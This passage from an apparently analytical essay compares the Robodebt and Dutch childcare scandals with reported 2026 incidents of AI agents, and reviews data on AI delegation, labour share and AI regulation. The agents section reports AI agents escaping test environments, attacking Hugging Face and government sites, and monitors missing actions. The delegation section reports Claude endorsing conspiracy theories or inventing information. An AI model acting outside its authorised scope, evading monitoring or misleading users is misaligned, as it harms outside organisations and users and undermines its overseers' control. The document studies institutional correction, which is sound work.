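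The inquiry depended on a change of government. Labor promised one during the 2022 election campaign and set it up that August. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024) puts its budget at about A$30 million. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations. They included publishing the rules that automated systems follow, publishing important tribunal decisions, and considering a new body to audit automated decisions. Each of these would have made a scheme like Robodebt easier to detect or challenge.

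### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority pays parents part of the cost of childcare in advance, and the parents pay the rest. For years, officials and courts read the law to mean that parents who could not prove they had paid their full share had to return the whole year's benefit. Suppose a family received €10,000 and owed €2,000 itself, but could prove it had paid only €1,800. The tax authority could demand all €10,000 back.

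This rule became more dangerous as politicians demanded tougher action against fraud, especially after journalists exposed a scheme by Bulgarian criminals in 2013. The tax authority set up anti-fraud teams, and in 2014 one of them stopped the benefits of about 300 families who used a childminding agency in Eindhoven. The team treated the whole group as suspects without establishing that each family had cheated.

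Automation was only part of this scandal. From 2013, the authority used a model that learned from past cases to score applications for risk, and applicants without Dutch nationality could get higher scores. The model helped decide whom officials checked. But officials, not the model, chose the Eindhoven families, and the rule that ruined so many parents came from people's interpretation of the law. The model made it easier to find parents to apply that rule to.

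Parents and their lawyers complained from the start. In March 2017, Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser at the authority, wrote that it had acted wrongly in the Eindhoven case and should compensate the families. Her managers did not follow her advice, and parliament did not see the memo until 2020. The national ombudsman publicly recommended compensation in August 2017. After that, reporters at RTL Nieuws and the newspaper *Trouw* kept investigating, and two members of parliament, Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, kept asking ministers for documents.

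For most of this time, the Council of State, the highest court for such disputes, repeatedly upheld the all-or-nothing rule. In October 2019 it reversed its position and held that the authority could reduce its demands to a proportionate amount.

Parliament then set up an inquiry with eight members from governing and opposition parties. It began on 2 July 2020 and reported on 17 December (Van Dam, 2020, *Toespraak Chris van Dam bij de presentatie van het verslag*). The Tweede Kamer's *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice", 2020) blamed almost every part of the state, including, according to Nextens, the cabinet, parliament, two ministries, the courts and the tax authority. Five days after the report, the responsible junior ministers told parliament that many parents had never stood a chance and that the state had violated basic principles of the rule of law (*Brief van de staatssecretarissen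 van Financiën en Sociale Zaken en Werkgelegenheid*, 2020).

The cabinet resigned on 15 January 2021, the day it sent parliament its formal response. The Eerste Kamer's *Toelichting Catshuisregeling Kinderopvangtoeslag* (2021) lists an explanation of the compensation scheme among the documents sent that day. The scheme offered each affected parent at least €30,000. The data protection authority later fined the tax authority €2.75 million for unlawfully using applicants' nationality. Mark Rutte, who had resigned as prime minister, won the election in March and later led another government of the same four parties.

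Compensating the parents has taken longer than the inquiry did. In 2020, officials expected to compensate about 26,000 parents, but they eventually recognised more than 40,000. At €30,000 each, the minimum payments come to more than €1.2 billion, and estimates of the total cost soon passed €5 billion. Many parents waited years for a decision on their further losses. In February 2024, a second parliamentary inquiry, into fraud policy more broadly, warned that a similar scandal could happen again.

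### AI agents outside their permitted scope

An AI agent is a system that uses tools, such as a web browser or a programming environment, to carry out a task in many steps without a person approving each one. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents left the company's test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI had not told them to do this.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges in a lawsuit filed on 16 November that OpenAI missed an early chance to prevent its AI agents from attacking Hugging Face. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió haber perdido el control de sus agentes de IA autónomos* (2026) describes the alleged sequence. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but staff thought the activity was part of the test and let it continue. Testing stopped after a disruption on 4 July and resumed three days later. About 700 agents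 then attacked Hugging Face, whose security team spent two weeks repairing the damage.

California Attorney General Bonta says in his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that OpenAI claims to have learned of the attack only when Hugging Face informed it, days later. OpenAI's technical report dates the attack to 11–13 July and the company's discovery of its agents' role to 20 July. So the company found out what its agents had done about a week after the attack and 23 days after the alert.

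OpenAI then looked for other incidents and found many. IANS's *OpenAI alerts over 100 organisations of AI agent incidents* (2026) reports that the company was searching about 50 petabytes of data and expected this to take months. It had notified more than 100 organisations by 26 September, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). OpenAI says the attack on Hugging Face is the most serious incident it has found so far.

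Some of the notices came late. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI's models reached non-public data on Australian government websites in June. The complaint says that the incidents OpenAI and others identified after the July attack included intrusions into foreign government databases, some of which held sensitive health information. If the Australian incident was one of these, OpenAI could not have warned the Australian government until weeks after the intrusion.

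Other companies besides OpenAI were affected. In late July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during tests going back to April, and in September it disclosed a fourth incident. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that Meta had found similar behaviour in its own testing, and that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models in its cyber tests. The institute's findings are particularly useful because they don't depend on a company choosing to disclose them.

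### The pauses

Both companies slowed down in response. Anthropic stopped its external cyber evaluations and suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks. On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused part of its training for two weeks. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) calls this the company's first pause in AI development over safety. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the pause to the Hugging Face attack and to early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might be dangerously good at hacking.

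These measures did not prevent another escape. On 20 September, a research model gained limited access to the internet during training. OpenAI said it contained this incident, a faster response than in July. Five days later, it announced a wider pause, hours after disclosing that its agents had also behaved unexpectedly on US government websites over the summer. It promised to resume only when confident that it had additional safeguards (Condon, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, 2026).

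OpenAI ended that pause on 1 October, when it resumed training its most advanced models, and announced this on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Before resuming, the company had teams of its own agents look for ways out of their restricted environments, fixed the weaknesses they found and limited internet access.

In a statement quoted in ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI says the pause lasted 11 days, while California says it lasted five. They probably count from different starting dates. The model got out on 20 September, 11 days before 1 October, and five full days passed between the announcement of the pause and the resumption.

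In late September, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Shelving it probably cost the company more than pausing research for a few days, since competitors were ready to sell to the same customers. OpenAI did not abandon the line of models, and by November Inc. Russia was reporting on the uncertain release of a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

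### The cases side by side

| | Robodebt | Dutch childcare benefits | OpenAI's agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm began | 2015 | 2014 at the latest | June 2026 at the latest |
| Early internal warning | November 2014, legal advice | March 2017, legal advice | 27 June 2026, monitoring alert |
| Who forced a response | Claimants, their lawyers and a court | Parents, the ombudsman, journalists and members of parliament | Hugging Face |
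| Main obstacle | Ministers and officials defended the scheme | Courts upheld the all-or-nothing rule, and managers set aside advice | Staff misread the alert |
| Practice or attack stopped | November 2019 | October 2019 | July 2026, but another agent escaped in September |
| Time from that warning to a response | 5 years | 2 years 7 months | 23 days |
| Known to be affected | About 433,000 people | More than 40,000 parents | More than 100 organisations notified |
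| Repair and cost | Debts cancelled, about A$752 million to refund, and A$587 million in further settlements | At least €30,000 per parent, and more than €5 billion in total | Two weeks of repairs at Hugging Face, with no public total |

The much shorter delay in 2026 is weak evidence that institutions have become better at correcting failures, because the two cases are not strictly comparable. A security team can see that somebody has broken into its computers, and nobody at Hugging Face had to prove that the attack was wrong. The welfare claimants had to persuade officials who believed, or found it convenient to believe, that the claimants owed the money. Recovering money from claimants was also the purpose of Robodebt, whereas OpenAI had no policy of attacking Hugging Face to defend.

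### How far the cases support adaptation

In all three cases, somebody found the harm and the organisation responsible eventually acted. The two welfare cases support the adaptation reply especially strongly because the people harmed obtained court rulings, public inquiries and large sums of money despite having little economic power. They could not strike, and the state did not depend much on their taxes. In the correction model, the chance of recovery depends heavily on whether people need their own influence to repair a loss. These claimants relied on the influence of others, such as publicly funded lawyers, reporters and opposition politicians.

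But these helpers were independent of the systems they challenged. A judge could understand the law on averaging without the welfare office's computer, and *Trouw* could publish without the tax authority's permission. The Dutch appeals process lacked this independence in practice while the Council of State shared the tax authority's reading of the law, so parents could appeal repeatedly and still lose.

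Correction came too late for many people. A claimant who received a false debt notice in 2016 might have spent three years repaying it before the government admitted its mistake. Such delays don't necessarily refute the adaptation reply, because it concerns permanent losses and these governments did eventually reverse course. But the delays matter more if new harms arrive often. A government that introduces one harmful system every ten years and takes five years to correct it has one operating half the time. If it introduces one every year and still takes five years to correct each, about five are operating at any time.

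The strongest evidence against the adaptation reply is that people with authority ignored warnings. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that slow diffusion gives institutions time to respond. The Australian government had that time, since its lawyers objected to the Robodebt scheme before it sent the first notice, but it spent the time defending the scheme. In a statement titled *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, the Prime Minister of Australia said ministers dismissed or ignored concerns for almost five years. The Prime Minister was a political opponent of those ministers, but the Royal Commission's chronology broadly supports the statement.

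Institutions seem to learn from scandals, though unevenly. OpenAI contained the September escape much faster than the July attack, and Dutch civil servants showed no automation bias in an experiment soon after the benefits scandal. But the September escape happened only a month after OpenAI had announced stronger safeguards.

### How far they support control

Humans could have stopped Robodebt at any time. The minister could have ended income averaging by instructing the department to stop, and staff still knew how to calculate a debt by hand. The government therefore had effective control of the scheme but failed to correct it. The control reply is correct that people were in charge, but this didn't help claimants while those people preferred to continue the scheme. Much the same is true of the Dutch tax authority.

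In July, by contrast, OpenAI had the legal right and the technical means to stop its agents, but it could not use them because it did not know what the agents were doing. For about a week, it had only nominal control over some of them. It stopped them once it found out, and no agent appears to have prevented this. The episode supports the claim that developers can still switch off their systems if they notice that they need to.

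The pauses add to that evidence by showing that a leading company will interrupt important work even at some disadvantage to itself, which not everybody would have predicted. But few outsiders depended on that work, and the pauses were too short to test whether a company would hold back for long while its rivals went ahead.

OpenAI decided for itself when it was safe to resume, but METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, examined its internal systems. On 22 October they reported several new weaknesses, including one that could have let hundreds of an agent's actions go unmonitored. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards. The two organisations said they had not verified the fixes.

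Governments also depend heavily on what OpenAI tells them. California says the company admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but had made only 27 incidents public. The larger figure comes from the company's own reports, which probably vary widely in severity, and is not a count of confirmed attacks. California Attorney General Rob Bonta began demanding information on 30 September, and he alleges that OpenAI sent mostly material it had already published. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes a similar demand by a coalition of 15 states.

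OpenAI rejects the claim that it systematically neglects safety. It says it investigated the attack in detail, published its findings and strengthened its monitoring, and that the lawsuit singles out one company for a risk that all large developers share. No court has ruled on the allegations. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) notes that OpenAI called the July attack a "warning shot".

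The lawsuit, which came four months after the attack, is an attempt at correction from outside the company. If California wins, a judge could order OpenAI to change how it tests its models, and OpenAI would no longer decide alone what counts as safe enough. Bonta also wants penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If a court found one violation for each of 80 incidents, the two named OpenAI companies would owe $400,000 in total. Orders to change its practices would matter much more to OpenAI than penalties on this scale.

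### Failures that leave no report

Somebody discovered every case here, so case reports mislead readers about how often institutions correct themselves. Suppose that 100 public bodies adopt harmful systems. Staff quietly fix 50 within a month, inquiries expose 20 after several years, and nobody ever detects the other 30. A researcher who reads only inquiry reports sees 20 cases, all corrected after a long delay. The true rate of correction is 70 per cent, and most corrections were fast. The reports therefore make institutions look more reliable, but slower to correct harm, than they are.

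The undetected failures are also likely to differ from the detected ones. Robodebt sent its victims letters demanding money. Many of them paid because they assumed the government was right or no longer had old payslips to check, but others knew that the sum was wrong and complained. If a system failed to tell people about a benefit they were entitled to, they would not know they had lost money, so they would not complain to an ombudsman or a journalist. Much of the loss that Kulveit and colleagues describe is of this kind. For example, nobody notifies voters that their opinions matter slightly less to the government each year.

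Researchers can sometimes estimate how many incidents nobody has found by comparing two independent searches, as ecologists do to count fish. Suppose a company finds 50 incidents and outside investigators find 20, of which 10 are also on the company's list. The company found half of the outsiders' incidents, so it probably found about half of all incidents, which puts the total at about 100. The two searches found 60 different incidents, so about 40 remain undiscovered. If some incidents are hard for anyone to detect, the true number is higher.

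This works only if the outsiders can search for themselves, as some already do. Transluce, a non-profit research lab that evaluates AI, reported that agents apparently belonging to OpenAI had tried and failed to hack into a US Department of Education website. OpenAI had not confirmed this. In November, OpenAI said it would let Transluce and three other organisations study its internal systems. One of them, Apollo Research, may examine only models and training periods agreed in advance, and OpenAI can withhold material for security or intellectual property reasons. An estimate based on Apollo's search would cover only the incidents within those limits.

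## Measurements of AI in use: delegation, incomes and new rules

AI companies hold most of the records of how people use their systems, so the largest studies of delegation depend on what a company chooses to search for and publish, as do the counts of OpenAI's incidents. Outsiders can check income statistics and new laws more easily, but many things besides AI affect both.

### Conversations in which people hand over their judgement

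*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 1.5 million conversations that members of the public had with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, in one week of December 2025. Sharma and McCain work at Anthropic, which sells Claude. The other two researchers, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, had already warned about the danger as co-writers of *Gradual Disempowerment*.

They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that the person's beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions do not fit their values. In one of their examples, a woman is deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An AI assistant might convince her that the forest is only scrubland. It might lead her to put jobs above wildlife when she cares more about wildlife. Or she might submit a public comment it drafted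 that does not express her view, because she is short of time.

Researchers can seldom tell from a transcript what someone truly values, so Sharma and colleagues mostly rated the potential for this kind of harm, from "none" to "severe". In a mild case involving value judgements, a user occasionally asks for Claude's opinion on a moral question. In a severe case, the user systematically leaves moral questions to Claude. In a severe case involving beliefs, Claude confirms a delusion or invents information. A small Claude model first discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a larger one rated the rest. The approximate rates in the table come from Anthropic's published summary.

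| What the conversation could distort | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | 1 in 50 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

In about 1 conversation in 2,100, a user showed signs of having adopted a false belief, sometimes a conspiracy theory that Claude had endorsed. In about 1 in 5,600, a user seemed to have acted against their own values, typically by sending a message Claude had drafted and then regretting it. These figures are probably too low, because people who later regret something may never return to tell Claude. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, compared with less than 1 per cent of those about software.

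The rates for "severe" are less certain than the table suggests, and Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their figures as precise. They report that over 95 per cent of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's. That is a lenient test on a four-level scale, since a model that rated everything "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe".

To look for a trend, they rated more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10 per cent. It also rose within the riskiest topics, so a shift towards those topics cannot fully explain the rise.

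A change in who leaves feedback might explain the rise. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 rated conversations have this potential and 500 are complaints about basic mistakes. If a better model cuts the complaints to 100, the same 50 conversations are among 600, so their share rises from 5 to 8.3 per cent. Users may also have become more willing to discuss personal problems with Claude.

Users were more likely than average to give a thumbs-up to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. Approval fell below average when users appeared to have acted against their values, but remained high among those who had adopted false beliefs. This is some evidence for the scenario in *thoughts on gradual disempowerment* in which people come to prefer assistants that weaken them. Training an AI only to win immediate approval might make the problem worse. In a separate test, though, a model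 that Anthropic uses to score answers during training neither strongly encouraged nor strongly discouraged such responses.

The study leaves out much of what the erosion hypothesis is about. Sharma and colleagues do not count the loss of a skill as disempowerment unless people need that skill to see the world accurately or to act on their values. A benefits officer would score "none" if she let AI decide every claim, believed nothing false and was happy with the results, even if her ministry could no longer work without the system.

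Both sides would have expected low rates in 2025. A rise is somewhat more likely if people are losing influence, but the feedback sample is too unreliable to give the rise much weight. Anthropic chose to look for the problem and publish the results, which fits the adaptation reply, although detecting a problem is only the first step in correcting it.

### Work handed over to AI

In early 2025, Anthropic found that people delegated the task to Claude in 43 per cent of cases and worked on it with Claude in the other 57 per cent, according to Axios' *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy* (2025). Later that year, Anthropic found that delegation made up about half of use on its consumer service and 77 per cent among businesses that had built Claude into their own software. The business figure is higher partly because software often calls Claude without anyone there to talk to it, so the difference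 between 43 and 77 per cent does not measure growth over the year.

People are also leaving AI to work alone for longer. Anthropic measured how long its programming agent, Claude Code, worked before handing control back to the user. The longest 0.1% of these stretches lasted at least about 25 minutes in autumn 2025 and more than 45 minutes by January 2026. The increase was smooth across model releases, which suggests that users' growing trust contributed to it.

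Employers do not always decide how much work is delegated to AI. *The 'shadow AI economy' is booming* (Lichtenberg, 2025) reports a study in which workers at more than 90 per cent of companies used personal chatbot accounts for their jobs, often without approval, while only 40 per cent of companies had official subscriptions. Narayanan and Kapoor expect caution to slow adoption where mistakes are dangerous, but a cautious policy will have less effect if employees ignore it.

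In *Humans in the Loop*, a study for the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Armstrong and Shah (2026) examined more than twenty companies in health care, retail, finance and manufacturing. They found that staff moved from doing tasks to supervising them where companies introduced generative AI. At Mass General Brigham, a hospital network, doctors edited AI-drafted replies to patients instead of writing their own. Some customer service representatives now oversee a bot's conversations with customers. Lawyers review clauses that AI has found or drafted.

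The companies were automating individual tasks, and none aimed to automate a whole job. They were also selective. Staff at one large insurer proposed more than 300 uses in 2023, and about thirty went into operation. Armstrong and Shah found no consistent effect on the skills jobs required, and they stress that employers have a lot of freedom to design the new roles well or badly.

Some of their other findings fit the control reply less well. Over time, many of the companies stopped building their own AI tools and bought them from suppliers, which leaves fewer employees who understand how the tools work. One financial firm worried that its staff were collaborating less. People who ask AI what a colleague would say save that colleague's time but lose a conversation that both might have learned from, as Hartzog and Silbey would predict.

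Google's Digital Future Initiative helped fund the research, and the companies were mostly large ones willing to discuss their experiments. Interviews also cannot establish how often the new supervisors catch a serious mistake. The move into supervision therefore fits both accounts. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that a growing share of work will consist of controlling AI, while supporters of the erosion hypothesis see this as a stage before the supervisors become unnecessary. In CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of*, the AI researcher Margaret Mitchell proposes keeping people involved at fixed steps, even though this slows the work. Employers who accepted slower work to do this would give better evidence of adaptation than employers who kept supervisors only as long as they needed them.

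### AI research that AI leads

Delegation has grown much faster inside Anthropic. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the company says Claude "led" 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Leading means Claude can complete most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervises. In more than 90 per cent of the work, Claude either led or did large parts of a task under close human direction. It did not work fully autonomously in any area Anthropic measured.

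IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes how Anthropic produced these figures. The company drew about 15,000 tasks from work records and internal messages of July 2026 and sorted them into categories. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated how automated it was, so Anthropic was using its own product to judge that product. The figures are also weak evidence about who makes the most important decisions, since one choice about what to research next can matter more than many routine experiments.

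METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides a partial outside check. METR reviewed internal data and interviewed staff over about eleven weeks. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and thought that help from AI accounted for much of the increase. METR's uncertainty range was roughly 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

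METR was estimating the speed of progress, so its result does not confirm the 26 per cent. Readers also cannot check its reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying that revealing what drives the speedup would help other developers go faster. He may be right, but then the public has to trust either the company or an evaluator it let in. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the same problem across the whole field, where evidence comes almost entirely from patchy, voluntary releases.

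Human oversight at Anthropic has become thin relative to the amount of work its agents do. In August, about 30,000 agents were running at once on its main internal platform, and they made more than a billion decisions that month. An automated monitor checked every action and blocked about one in 47,000. A second system flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review and passed about 50 to people. Employees also see the results of the agents they supervise, so human oversight isn't limited to those 50 transcripts. But The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review has become the bottleneck in the company's programming. Every competitor with the same bottleneck has a reason to review less, as Kulveit and colleagues describe.

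The rise from under 1 per cent to 26 per cent in six months is the hardest of the measurements to reconcile with slow diffusion. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that Anthropic is exceptionally easy to automate, because its staff build the tools and no regulator has to approve each internal use. A hospital or a tax office faces many more obstacles. The rise is therefore good evidence that delegation can be fast under favourable conditions, but not that it will be fast elsewhere.

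### Labour's share of income

The labour share is the part of national income that pays for work, and the rest goes to the owners of capital. Kulveit and colleagues start from the premise that the labour share has been stable at about 60 per cent. If AI replaced most workers, that share should fall a long way, and people would lose much of their influence as earners and taxpayers.

The premise is wrong for the United States. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' measure of the labour share in businesses outside farming was above 60 per cent for most of the second half of the twentieth century, then began a long decline around 2000. In the third quarter of 2025 it was 53.8 per cent on the bureau's first estimate, the lowest since the series began in 1947.

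The decline elsewhere is smaller or disputed. The International Labour Organization estimated in 2024 that labour's share of global income had fallen from 53.9 per cent in 2004 to 52.3 per cent, with about 40 per cent of that drop occurring in the pandemic years of 2020 to 2022. The economists Germán Gutiérrez and Sophie Piton argue that much of the apparent fall in other rich countries comes from differences in how statisticians treat housing and the self-employed. When they corrected for this, the share was fairly stable in every major economy they studied except the United States.

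The level of the labour share also depends on how statisticians define pay for work. Suppose a country's income is 100, of which employees earn 50, owners receive 40 and self-employed people make 10. The labour share is 50 per cent if statisticians count none of the self-employed income as pay for work, 60 per cent if they count all of it, and about 57 per cent if they count two thirds. So "about 60 per cent" is a defensible figure, but a gap between one country's 60 per cent and another's 52 may reflect only a difference in method.

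Most of the decline in labour's share of American income happened before anyone used large language models at work. Economists have blamed import competition, weaker unions, the growing dominance of a few very profitable companies, and earlier kinds of automation. A further fall over the next few years would not by itself show that AI was the cause. Allen's history of British wages is another reason for caution, because labour's share in Britain fell for decades and then recovered.

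The American figures also show that income and political dependence are only loosely connected. The US government still gets more than four fifths of its revenue from payroll taxes and taxes on individuals' incomes. Some of that revenue comes from dividends and other capital income, but the government remains very far from the position of a Gulf monarchy, even though labour's share of income has fallen by roughly a seventh. The erosion hypothesis predicts that this tax base will eventually shrink too, but it has not done so yet.

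### Adoption by firms and jobs for young people

Estimates of how many firms use AI vary widely. In a 2025 McKinsey survey, 88 per cent of organisations reported using it somewhere. The US Census Bureau, whose survey includes many small firms, put the share at 18 per cent in late 2025 or early 2026 and 22 per cent eight months later, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026) and the economist Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026). About half of American workers said in January 2026 that they used AI.

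A rise of four percentage points in eight months is steady rather than explosive. At that rate, about half of American businesses would be using AI in another four and a half to five years. AI use can also spread well before it has much effect. In a survey by the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, companies credited AI with a productivity gain of only 1.8 per cent in 2025. These figures fit Narayanan and Kapoor's account quite well, but they do not contradict the erosion hypothesis, which allows for slow progress.

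The evidence on young workers is more contested. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used records from ADP, a large American payroll company. They found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 had fallen in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, relative to less exposed work. Older workers in the same occupations did not see a similar decline. By the August 2026 update, the gap had reached 19 per cent, although Brynjolfsson and colleagues still saw no widespread displacement across the economy.

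*Closing the AI Hype Gap* (Hamel and Zanini, 2026) describes a rival explanation from a study led by Morgan Frank of the University of Pittsburgh. Hiring for entry-level jobs exposed to AI started to weaken in early 2022, months before ChatGPT appeared. Nearly half of what was then a 16 per cent decline had happened by June 2023. Frank and his co-authors doubt that companies could have automated hundreds of thousands of jobs so quickly. They point instead to rising interest rates and to technology companies shrinking after a pandemic hiring boom. Researchers at the Economic Innovation Group, an American think tank, reached a similar conclusion.

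This is a strong objection to blaming AI for the first half of the decline, but it doesn't rule out AI as a cause of the second half. If the 16 and 19 per cent figures are comparable, roughly 8 to 11 points of the gap appeared after June 2023, when companies had better AI and more time to use it. AI may not have caused all of that later increase, since the effects of a hiring slump can last for years.

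In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys about chatbots to official records of pay and hours for 25,000 workers in eleven exposed occupations. Two years after ChatGPT's release, they could rule out average effects on earnings or hours of more than about 2 per cent. An average across all ages could still hide losses among beginners.

If AI is reducing entry-level hiring, firms may later have too few experienced people to supervise it. Kulveit and colleagues' idea of anticipatory disinvestment implies that this could happen even where AI does not yet work well. But the precedent reply is also consistent with a generation suffering during the transition, so young workers' losses alone would not favour either side.

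### What governments and companies tightened and loosened

Governments passed many AI laws in 2025 and 2026, but delayed or withdrew some of them. The table lists the changes most relevant to human control, along with voluntary commitments by companies.

| Rule or commitment | Change | What it involves | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| US presidential order of 2023 | Revoked, January 2025 | Developers no longer had to report safety tests under it | None |
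| EU AI Act, banned practices | In force, February 2025 | Bans uses such as social scoring | National authorities can impose fines |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | In force, August 2025 | Developers document models and, for the most powerful, assess and reduce risks | The European Commission could not impose fines until August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Postponed, July 2026 | Duties such as human oversight move from August 2026 to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products | None under these duties before then |
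| Illinois law on therapy | In force, August 2025 | Bans AI from providing therapy | State fines of up to $10,000 per violation |
| Illinois law on employment | In force, January 2026 | Bars discriminatory uses of AI and requires notice to workers | Workers can bring complaints |
| California law on advanced models | In force, January 2026 | Large developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents | Attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation |
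| California law on companion chatbots | In force, January 2026 | Requires safeguards, including for users at risk of suicide | People harmed can sue |
| New York's RAISE Act | Signed December 2025, in effect from January 2027 | Safety plans and incident reports from large developers | State fines |
| Anthropic's pledge to pause | Weakened, February 2026 | No promise to pause when it lacks a clear lead | None from outside |
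| White House accord | Signed September 2026 | Six companies promise internal controls and outside auditors | Voluntary |

The laws that took effect or passed outnumber the ones that governments revoked or delayed, but they differ greatly in importance. The postponed European duties cover AI used in hiring, lending, schools and welfare across 27 countries, and include the requirement for effective human oversight. *The National Law Review* reported in July 2026 that the same amending law introduced a ban on AI-generated intimate images, but that ban is narrow and matters less than the delay.

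Governors weakened or blocked some rules before they became law. The New York legislature approved fines of up to $10 million for a developer's first violation and $30 million for later ones, but the governor negotiated these down to $1 million and $3 million. In October 2025, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill that would have stopped employers from relying solely on software to discipline or dismiss staff. It would have protected effective control at work more directly than most of the laws in the table.

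The federal government has mostly resisted regulation, though in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. That vote is hard to explain if politicians simply obey the AI industry. But in December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state laws in court. In September 2026 he dismissed fears about AI as a hoax and rejected new rules, Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. The voluntary accord followed about two weeks later.

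### Passing a rule and enforcing it

New York City's law on hiring software shows that a law can change little in practice. Since July 2023, the city has required employers that screen job applicants with certain software to publish an independent bias audit. Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers in early 2024 and found audits from only 18. Employers can decide that the law does not cover their software, so a missing audit does not prove a violation, and violations are very hard to find.

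The city's enforcement was also weak. The responsible city agency reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. A state comptroller's audit, published in December 2025, found at least 17 possible cases at the same companies. The agency had also received only two complaints about such software in two years, probably because few applicants know that a program rejected them.

The newer laws handle this problem in different ways. Illinois requires employers to tell workers when they use AI in decisions such as hiring and promotion, which gives those workers a basis for complaint. California's law on advanced models protects employees who report dangers, but its largest penalty is only $1 million. The law's strictest duties apply to developers with yearly revenue above $500 million, for whom that is less than 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue. Older law may sometimes be more useful.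 California's lawsuit against OpenAI, for example, treats the escapes of the company's agents as a public nuisance, a legal concept centuries older than AI.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) says that governance is struggling to keep up with AI. Both sides of the debate could have predicted a mixture of new laws, delays and patchy enforcement. The European Union had a practical reason for its delay, since the technical standards companies needed in order to comply were not ready. Waiting for workable standards is adaptation if the duties take effect in December 2027, but a second postponement would look much more like institutional erosion.

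Anthropic's changed pledge fits the erosion hypothesis better than most of these events, because competition was the stated reason. The company had promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), it no longer promises this when it lacks a significant lead over its competitors. The pledge therefore offers the least protection when rivals are close and the temptation to cut corners is greatest. But a company can do more or less than it promises. Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had paused some of its higher-risk training for several weeks.

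The company has since accepted more outside scrutiny. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to give evaluators from several organisations access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom thezvi quotes, concluded from her colleagues' report that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its own safety policy. McCandlish said that Anthropic would publish its own view of where it stands against that policy, along with new safety measures. Anthropic wrote the threshold, holds the evidence and will decide whether the threshold has been crossed, so outsiders can press it to act, but the policy gives them no power to force it.

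## Which observations would separate the replies from the erosion hypothesis

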